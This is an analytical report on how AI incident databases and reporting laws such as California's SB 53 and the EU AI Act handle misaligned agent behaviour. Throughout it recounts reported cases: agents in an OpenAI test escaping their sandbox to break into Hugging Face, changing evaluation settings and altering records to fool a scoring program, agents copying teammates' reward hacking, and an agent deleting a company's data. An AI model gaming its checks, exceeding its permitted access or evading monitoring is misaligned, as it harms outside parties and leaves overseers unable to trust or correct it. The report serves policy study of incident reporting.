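The fourth case is a set of laboratory experiments on *reward hacking*, getting a good score in a way the tester did not intend. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat without consequences. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

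In the fifth case, which is hypothetical, the owner of the household's email assistant at first approves every payment, then lets it make small ones without her approval, and raises the limit each year because nothing has gone wrong. After five years she no longer knows which firms she pays, or how to cancel a contract without the assistant's help. If a bank or a ministry gradually handed decisions to an AI system in the same way, people could lose control of important decisions without any single event to report.

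### What the rules imply

This table applies the catalogues' published rules to the five cases. None of its labels comes from the catalogues' own records.

| Case | ATLAS grade | OWASP category | AIID status | OECD status | MIT subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | None | Rogue Agents | Incident | Incident | 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals |
| Changed settings at OpenAI | None | Rogue Agents | Incident or issue | Incident or hazard | 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals |
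| Replit deletion | None | Rogue Agents, Excessive Agency | Incident | Incident | 7.1, or 7.3, lack of capability |
| Spreading cheating | None | Rogue Agents, Cascading Failures | Issue | Hazard | 7.6, multi-agent risks |
| Gradual loss of control | None | None | Issue at most | Hazard | 5.2, loss of human agency |

The ATLAS column is the same for every case because an ATLAS technique is an attacker's method, and none of the cases has an attacker. Vaid's result could support the grade "feasible" only if MITRE described a technique in which somebody plants a cheating agent to corrupt the other agents.

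The changed settings are the hardest to classify. AIID normally excludes failures that stay inside testing, and OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm, much like the robot that detects its fault and shuts itself down. But by then agents had gained administrator access, and OpenAI later rebuilt a computer cluster, a database and storage systems. An editor could reasonably count the need to rebuild them as harm to OpenAI's property. Under the OECD's definitions, the same judgement would determine whether the event was an incident or a hazard.

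The MIT code for the Replit deletion would depend on how the source worded it, as it did for the household's deleted bills. Vaid's paper would not add an entry to MIT's repository, which takes risks from classifications and not from experiments. The table gives the subdomain where the risk would go if a classification included it.

The OECD's definition of a hazard covers a "circumstance" as well as an event, so a slow loss of control qualifies. But the OECD's monitor depends on news articles, so it would detect a speech about losing control much sooner than an actual loss of control.

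### What the catalogues recorded

The actual records are patchier.

| Case | Catalogue | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | AIID | One incident with 12 reports |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OECD monitor | At least eight entries, the first with the label "AI incident" |
| Changed settings at OpenAI | AIID | No mention of 19 July in the record of the break-in, which lists OpenAI as a harmed party |
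| Changed settings at OpenAI | OECD monitor | A mention of attacks on OpenAI in an August entry about the break-in |
| Replit deletion | AIID | An incident |
| Replit deletion | OWASP | An example under Rogue Agents |
| Gradual loss of control | OECD monitor | Hazards based on public warnings, such as Elon Musk's about extinction |

Vaid's paper came out on 23 November, so a missing record in early December would prove little about how the editors regard it.

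The AI Incident Database (AIID) entry *Incident 1604* lists OpenAI as developer, deployer and harmed party, alongside Hugging Face. Its notes cover events from the agents' activity in early July to a technical reconstruction that outside researchers published in September, but omit the activity of 19 July. The page shows no MIT code, so a researcher who searched AIID by MIT's misalignment category would miss the best-documented example.

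The OECD's eight entries on the break-in run from 21 July to 6 September. The monitor attaches new articles to an entry for only four days, and newspapers kept finding new details for weeks. Some later entries also cover more than the break-in. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) adds models from Meta and Anthropic. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) adds a programming site on which agents had posted more than 18,000 messages. Counting every entry would give eight break-ins instead of one, but deleting seven as duplicates would also remove the record of the wiki takeover.

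The monitor's reasons also need checking. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the break-in as an incident because it disrupted "critical infrastructure". A website for sharing AI models is a doubtful example, though harm to property would have justified the same label. The entry also says that no customer data was stolen, but OpenAI's August report describes an agent downloading a private file from a user's account. The monitor writes its summary when it adds an entry, so the summary can still contain claims that later reports have corrected.

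AIID's other records show that an incident can be included even if the agent did little damage. Incident 1542 concerns an OpenClaw agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, while ignoring her commands to stop. But such records are rare. Atherton put 11 of the 148 incidents that AIID added from May to July 2026 in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least six of the 11 had a human attacker, judging by their titles, and only the OpenClaw case and the break-in clearly involve agents acting against their operators' wishes. Atherton warns that such counts partly reflect what editors chose to research, and several agent cases from late July missed the cut-off.

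### An attack without a threat actor

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose AI had attacked it. An ATLAS editor writing that week could reasonably have assumed that a criminal was responsible and treated the methods as evidence for the top grade, "realized". On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. The same methods then no longer met the definition of "realized", which requires a threat actor.

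The next grade down, "Demonstrated", fits no better, because it is for red-team exercises and demonstrations, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in one. Although the break-in was a real intrusion into a working company, under a literal reading of MITRE's definitions it gets no higher grade than a laboratory result or a test would.

MITRE could count the agents themselves as the threat actor, since it made little difference to the people defending Hugging Face's servers whether a person had ordered the attack. But that would change the meaning of the top grade, which currently shows that people who attack systems for their own ends have managed to use a technique. The agents in July had the computing budget of a leading AI company, which few such people have. A separate label for attacks by unsupervised agents would record that a technique was used in a real attack without implying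 that human attackers have managed to use it.

The practical loss is probably smaller for individual techniques than for the overall picture. Criminals already use many of the methods involved, such as logging in with passwords left exposed online, so one more case would not change most grades. But ATLAS has no place to record that the agents chose the target themselves. A company that used ATLAS to identify possible sources of attack would list criminals and foreign governments but not its own test programme.

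### When the safeguards work

On 3 August the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI of 19 events in which models had gone beyond what a routine hacking test allowed. OpenAI reported that two involved one of its models and the rest involved another company's. The institute ran the test on networks built to imitate real ones. AIID would normally class any event that stayed inside those networks as an "issue" at most.

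A similar failure counts as an incident if the model reaches a real company. Incident 1629 in the AI Incident Database, which has 16 reports, involved an Anthropic research model that could not reach the fictional target in its test. The model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into a real company's application, then stopped after recognising that the target was real. The behaviour may have been much the same in both tests.

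AIID has good reasons for this rule, since it collects harm and not tendencies. The trouble comes when people use its records to judge whether models are becoming better or worse behaved. The number of cases that escape from testing is

escapes = episodes of misbehaviour × share that safeguards fail to contain

The figures in this example are invented.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
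|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of misbehaviour | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Share not contained | 1% | 0.25% | 4% |
| Escapes | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Between the first year and the second, models misbehave four times as often, but better safeguards keep the number of escapes at ten. In the third year, the models misbehave only as often as in the first, but worse safeguards lead to four times as many escapes. A reader who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the models' behavior stayed the same in the second year and got worse in the third.

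Leaving out contained attempts matters more for misalignment than for most other dangers. The agents in July spent days looking for a way around their safeguards, whereas a faulty brake does not look for a way around the emergency system that compensates for it. So the fact that a safeguard held one day was poor evidence that it would hold a few days later. Records of contained attempts would show how hard the models were trying to get past the safeguards, which a database of harm does not capture.

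### Warnings inside the company

The break-in followed a series of earlier incidents that nobody outside OpenAI could see. By the company's account, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on 12 May, asking for a file it could not find. On 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service and made it unavailable.

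The public learned of these events in August, after Hugging Face detected an intruder. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking the site. If Hugging Face had taken longer to notice the intrusion, or if the agents had attacked a site with weaker monitoring, the public might still not know about the events of May and June.

Even with full disclosure, AIID would not have listed these events as incidents. A note asking for a file harms nobody, and a few hours without an internal service is the kind of ordinary inconvenience that Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out. So the company decides whether to publish such events, and AIID's harm threshold excludes most of what it might publish. Yet a reader would have learned more about the danger from seeing all four warnings in a row than from most of AIID's incidents.

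There are probably many more such events. According to The Decoder, a separate METR report documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with outside researchers.

### Permissions and motives

If the household's assistant deletes the unpaid bills, OWASP's Excessive Agency category covers its permission to delete emails, and removing that permission is a sensible fix. But the category doesn't record why the assistant deleted the bills. If it misunderstood what "unpaid" meant, removing the permission solves the problem. If it was looking for the quickest way to empty the inbox, it may start marking the bills as paid instead, leaving the owner unaware that they are still due.

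The break-in shows the limits of thinking only about permissions. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents could write to the message board with the minimal permissions needed to install software. They gained nearly all their other access as they went. A permissions review before the test might have found little to remove except the ability to install software, which the test needed.

An entry that recorded only excessive permissions would leave out the reasons for the misbehavior, which suggest several repairs. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks, so checking the tasks in advance would have removed a common trigger. The agents also believed that the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They went to great lengths to defeat this check, which Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI had not switched on. OpenAI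 says that it had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and that persistence can amplify misalignment.

MIT's causal scheme has a field for intent, but the break-in shows that the entry can depend on which source the coder uses. OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of trying to solve the test. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. A coder who followed OpenAI's wording would choose "unintentional", while one who followed Wijk and colleagues would probably choose "intentional".

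AIID has tags for the developer, deployer, harmed party and system, but none for motive. Editors can describe a motive in the text of a record, but they seldom have evidence of one. The investigation of the break-in used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and roughly $400,000 worth of computing to analyse them. A volunteer editor could not investigate the OpenClaw agent or Replit's agent that way.

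### OWASP's Rogue Agents entry

Rogue Agents, the tenth entry in OWASP's list for agents, is the closest thing to a misalignment category in a security catalogue. OWASP (2025) introduced it as covering "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gave the Replit deletion as its example. Working through this list will therefore lead a security team to consider what an agent might do without an attacker, whereas working through ATLAS or the LLM list would not.

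The boundaries of OWASP's ASI10 entry are loose. Microsoft summarises it as agents "drifting or being compromised" in ways that cause harmful behaviour beyond their intended scope. Only the compromised agents have an attacker behind them. Aikido, a security company, gives an example of each kind: an agent that keeps sending out data after a single prompt injection, and an agent told to cut costs that deletes the backups. Zealynx, another security company, interprets the entry in *OWASP ASI10 Explained* as being about misalignment proper, including reward hacking and agents that only pretend to comply.

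Putting hijacked agents and agents that misbehave without an attacker in one category does no harm for some defences. Aikido lists sandboxing, behaviour monitoring and kill switches, and a kill switch works whatever made the agent misbehave. But a count of rogue agents would be hard to interpret, because a rise could come from more hijacking or from worse models. The two causes also call for different investigations. After a hijacking, investigators look for the message that carried the attacker's instructions. In the case of the lost backups, they have to look at the goal the company set and how the developer trained the model.

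The July break-in also shows that a catalogue heading achieves little on its own. OpenAI had a sandbox and monitoring, and the monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff who saw it did not treat it as a reason to stop. A company could put in place every defence listed under Rogue Agents and still make the same decision.

The entry covers agents that go wrong individually or in groups, so it doesn't cover the gradual case. The household's assistant hasn't gone rogue when its owner raises the payment limit every year, because she made each decision herself and each was reasonable given the year before.

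### The dispute over laboratory evidence

Whether these gaps matter depends partly on how much misaligned behaviour there is to record. Most of the evidence of such behaviour comes from tests, and researchers disagree about what the tests show.

METR (2025) concluded from its own tests that reward hacking was a form of misalignment, because the models cheated despite knowing that this went against users' intentions. The transcripts from July fit that description. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but went ahead because the task was impossible and, in the words Axios quotes, "peers doing it".

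A sceptic would answer that OpenAI's test conditions made misbehaviour very likely. OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had removed safeguards to measure their full ability, and many of the agents had tasks with no honest solution. Newport treats the break-in as a test that went wrong and is wary of the headlines about rogue AI. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That claim rests on the company's word, because the METR investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

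Another objection is that models may behave differently when they think they are in a graded test. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) discusses an essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist that makes this argument and distinguishes a reflex triggered by the test setting from the pursuit of a goal. It also cites METR's statement that the wording of instructions and the design of the software around a model can affect how much cheating a test detects. If so, a rate of 94% in one experiment is weak evidence of the rate in a bank or a hospital.

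These objections are strong reasons not to use laboratory rates as forecasts, but weaker reasons to ignore the behaviour. AI companies grade their models constantly, so a failure that occurs only during grading still has many chances to occur, and the July failure damaged a company that had no part in the test. Replit's agent and the OpenClaw agent also went wrong in actual use, though much less is known about why.

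The July evidence looks more like reckless cheating than a secret plan against the people in charge. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a short summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They put a lot of effort into altering records of what they had done, but mostly to fool the scoring program. This is less alarming than a secret plan but still worrying, because a record altered to fool a program will mislead a person too.

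The three researchers had only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published version, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any important removals. The events of 19 July were outside their remit, so the account of the changed settings comes only from OpenAI.

Experiments can sometimes separate causes that an investigation cannot. In July, agents joined the attack after seeing others take part, but many of them also had impossible tasks, so either could have been the cause. Vaid could hold the task fixed and change only what an agent saw its teammates do. The experiments make it more believable that imitation contributed to the break-in, and the break-in is some evidence that the effect occurs outside experiments. AIID would file the break-in as an incident and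 the experiments as an issue at best, with no tags to link them.

### Is misalignment their job?

ATLAS and OWASP's LLM list can fairly leave out misalignment, because neither was presented as covering it. ATLAS is about attackers, and stretching that term to include every badly behaved program would make the catalogue less useful to the people who hunt attackers. This defence is weaker for OWASP's list for agents, whose scope includes misalignment through its Rogue Agents entry, and for AIID and the OECD's monitor, whose definitions of an incident do not mention attackers.

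Laboratory results could also crowd out records of real harm. Vaid's study alone involved far more agents than AIID has incidents. If every agent that cheated in a laboratory counted as an event, one paper could add more entries than AIID's editors have collected in total. A researcher can invent a new scenario in an afternoon and keep adjusting it until a model misbehaves. Recording these results should not take editors' time away from cases of real harm, such as a family losing money to a cloned voice.

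But careful counting answers most of this argument. If AIID kept one issue record for each finding, Vaid's 20,000 agents would produce one record or perhaps a few. Noting how the researchers arrived at the scenario would also help. For example, Vaid registered the 17 experiments in advance, which makes it harder to report only the settings that produced a striking result.

The argument for closing this gap depends on how people use the lists. Huwyler, for example, took the mix of incidents in AIID as evidence of which failures are most common in practice. If OWASP used incident records to rank agent risks, as it did for LLM risks in 2026, Rogue Agents would probably rank low because AIID's rules exclude most of the behaviour the entry describes, and the low rank would look like evidence that the behaviour is rare.

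A bank choosing an AI agent could make the same mistake with AIID's very low count for misalignment. The count would be low if models behaved well, but it would also be low if they often misbehaved in tests and developers had so far caught nearly all of the misbehavior there.

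## Do legal duties to report AI incidents cover what the catalogues leave out?

California and the European Union require some AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, who could therefore learn of failures that never reach the press. So far these duties fill few of the catalogues' gaps. Most of the duties apply only after serious harm, and the reports are confidential. A California official said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI told the EU's regulator about the break-in, although it is debatable whether EU law required that.

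### Who has to report, and how fast

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California followed with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

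| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days after discovery |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest cases |
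| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every frontier developer has to report, but the state can seek penalties only from those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

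Both EU duties use the same definition of a serious incident. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 gave August 2026 as the start of that duty. The guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models, as the law firm Freshfields points out.

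If the household's email assistant deleted the unpaid bills, probably none of these laws would require a report. Nobody would be hurt, the loss would be small, and an email assistant is unlikely to count as a high-risk system in the EU.

### California's definition of a critical safety incident

Under SB 53, a developer has to report four kinds of event:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
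2. A catastrophic risk, which the law defines separately, becomes reality and causes harm.
3. People lose control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers an injury as a result.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

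A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

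Under these thresholds, a foreign government could steal the weights of the world's most capable model, and the developer might have nothing to report because the theft injured no one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a legal analysis that also recommends changes to SB 53, gives this as an example of what the law does not cover.

A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that narrowed the law by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The fourth category still has no harm requirement, so it is the part of the law most relevant to the misaligned behaviour that the catalogues leave out.

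### Where the law separates tests from reality

The exemption for evaluations applies only to the fourth category, and only when the test was designed to elicit the deception. Suppose testers tell a model that they will soon replace it, to see whether it switches off its own activity log. The exemption applies if it does, but not if the same model switches off the log while fixing ordinary software for the company.

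A test designed to elicit some other behavior falls between these cases. OpenAI designed its July test to measure hacking skill, so agents that hid their actions from OpenAI were arguably doing something the test was not meant to elicit. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's wording does not go that far.

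The table compares SB 53 with the rules of the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD. None of the events in the table has an attacker, so ATLAS would not record any of them as a technique.

| Event | SB 53 | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model hides its actions in a test meant to provoke this | Not reportable | Issue | Hazard |
| A model hides its actions in a hacking test, without causing harm | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Issue | Hazard |
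| A model breaks into another company's servers, without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone | Not reportable unless the damage is enormous | Incident | Incident |
| Loss of control of a model causes a death | Reportable | Incident | Serious incident |

AIID's criterion is whether harm, or a credible near miss, reached anyone outside the test. SB 53's fourth category depends instead on what the testers were trying to provoke. The law can therefore cover deception that AIID would class as an issue at most, while leaving out a break-in that AIID would certainly record.

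Exempting provoked deception is reasonable because safety teams should be free to try to provoke it, and a company that had to report every case where they succeeded might run fewer of these tests. But the developer decides what its tests are for, so it could describe a broad safety test as designed to elicit any misbehaviour and use the exemption to avoid reporting deception that surprised its own staff.

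SB 53 gives the state another way to learn about misbehaviour inside a company. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. LawAI objects that the developer chooses which assessments to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by examining the risk less thoroughly.

Employees who work on these risks can also report to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. SB 53 protects them from retaliation. Their reports could reveal a warning that managers had dismissed, but this depends on one person being willing to take the personal risk.

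### Was a report due for the July events?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a California state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and no one had reported damage close to $1 billion.

The deception category is less clear. Later in August, METR's investigators reported that agents had altered records of their own actions, mostly to fool the program that scored them. That program was arguably part of OpenAI's monitoring, but it could also be argued that the agents wanted a better score and were not trying to deceive OpenAI. Even if the behaviour counted as deceiving OpenAI, someone would still have to decide whether it showed materially increased catastrophic risk, which LawAI says a developer cannot judge with confidence.

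It is also unclear whether the main model counted as a frontier model, because, as LawAI notes, public data does not show whether OpenAI used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it. A compute threshold will miss more capable models as developers learn to train them with less compute.

Read literally, the EU's AI Act would also not have required a report. LawAI explains that "property" in the Act's definition of a serious incident appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice for general-purpose AI avoid this problem by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though neither document binds the courts. OpenAI has signed the code, a voluntary set of commitments that asks signatories to report if their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to such a breach.

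The AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, but OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, went on sale on 9 July. LawAI considers Sol the more natural trigger for a report, which would then have to describe the internal model too. If only unreleased models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

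OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in but didn't report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The attorney general's investigation revealed more than SB 53 had. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that, according to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of withholding details of the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has been transparent and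 has shared information with the state.

If the allegation is correct, those 80 cases are several times the number of agent incidents AIID added from May to July. But outsiders can't tell how serious they were, because "loss of control" could cover both an agent that used a forbidden website for a minute and one that broke into a company.

### What the public can see

The public won't see individual reports under SB 53, because they are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's yearly reports begin in 2028, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk.

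A low number in California's first summary could mean that developers had few incidents, had many that fell below the threshold, or failed to report some. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

An anonymised total, even if accurate, would be of little use to AIID, whose editors need a specific event and an identifiable AI system for each entry. A catalogue could use the total to estimate how much it was missing, but not to add entries.

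Reports under the EU duties also go to regulators instead of the public. KQED contrasts this with data breaches, which California law requires hacked companies to disclose. No comparable law required OpenAI to tell the public about its part in the break-in.

### Better reports

The OECD's common reporting framework would make reported incidents easier to compare, but it wouldn't reveal unreported ones. SB 53 requires only four items in a report, while the OECD's form has 29. The four are the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. If California, the EU and AIID used the same fields, researchers could tell whether their records described the same event. The European Commission has said it wants its Article 73 rules to align with the framework.

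In January 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed that mandatory reports include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. The technical data and circumstances could help investigators work out why a system failed, and AIID's editors seldom have that information. SB 53 allows a developer to add to its first report but doesn't require it to, and doesn't give the state power to demand a technical investigation.

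Neither proposal helps with events below the legal threshold. Aviation handles such events through confidential near-miss reports. In the United States, pilots and other staff can send these reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. A similar system for AI could collect the contained failures that AIID usually excludes, such as the robot that shuts itself down.

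LawAI recommends that California require developers to report near misses and anything else they consider important to public safety, public health or national security. It would also require reports of several kinds of events whether or not they cause harm, including a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack autonomously. Developers can observe these events, so they would not have to estimate catastrophic risk before reporting them.

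The table applies the current law and LawAI's proposal to events at OpenAI in 2026. Apart from the state's view of the break-in, the answers are inferences from the wording.

| Event | SB 53 now | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May: an agent leaves other agents a note asking for a file | No | Only if OpenAI considers it important |
| 26 May: staff notice agents reaching the internet without permission | Probably not | Yes |
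| 4 July: agents overload an internal service | No | Only as a near miss, or if OpenAI considers it important |
| July: agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes |
| 19 July: agents change evaluation settings | Probably not | Yes |

Under the proposal and the existing 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the events of 26 May by 10 June, about a month before the break-in. A report might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI's own staff had the same information and let the testing continue. LawAI therefore also wants Cal OES to have the power to demand records, question witnesses and examine the systems involved.

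Legal reporting duties would still leave some gaps. Independent researchers who find that AI agents copy one another's cheating would have no duty to report it, and there is no incident to report when a household slowly hands its finances to an AI assistant.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has now asked California to strengthen it. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). LawAI reports that it directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers losses of control like the July break-in. On 18 November, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The agencies' recommendations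 won't change the definition in the statute unless the legislature amends it.

### Cost, liability and secrecy

Paperwork would not be a convincing reason for companies to oppose wider duties if the reports were short. If an employee spent a full day writing up each of the 80 alleged losses of control, the total would be 80 working days, less than half of one person's year.

The objection is stronger for near misses, since officials could not read a report on every blocked request. A reasonable compromise would be to require an individual report when a model gets past at least one safeguard, and a monthly count of the attempts the first safeguard stopped. Full investigations are far more expensive, so regulators would have to reserve them for the worst cases.

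Liability is a harder problem. California's lawsuit cites what OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to say less. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that reporting a serious incident under the EU rules isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That helps, but it doesn't stop a regulator from using the facts in a report.

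LawAI suggests a stronger protection modelled on aviation, a *safe harbour* from sanctions for those who report incidents. It should be narrow. A developer that promptly reports an agent's escape could avoid a fine for the escape, but a company whose servers the agent damaged should still be able to claim compensation. Protection should also end if the developer hides evidence or ignores repeated warnings. Otherwise a company could keep running a dangerous test and file a report after each failure.

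Secrecy has a legitimate purpose too, because a detailed account of how agents escaped could help criminals or show competitors how a company trains its models. California's legislature gave public safety as its reason for keeping the reports confidential. However, LawAI points out that SB 53 lets the state share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers who have the same weakness and could act on the information.

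Removing names will also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies train frontier models, and readers would recognise OpenAI at once from a sentence about agents attacking a model-sharing website. The state could instead warn other developers privately and immediately, then publish a short record once the flaw is fixed. AIID's editors could write an entry from a record that gave the date, the kind of system, what it did and which safeguard stopped it, without explaining how to repeat the attack.
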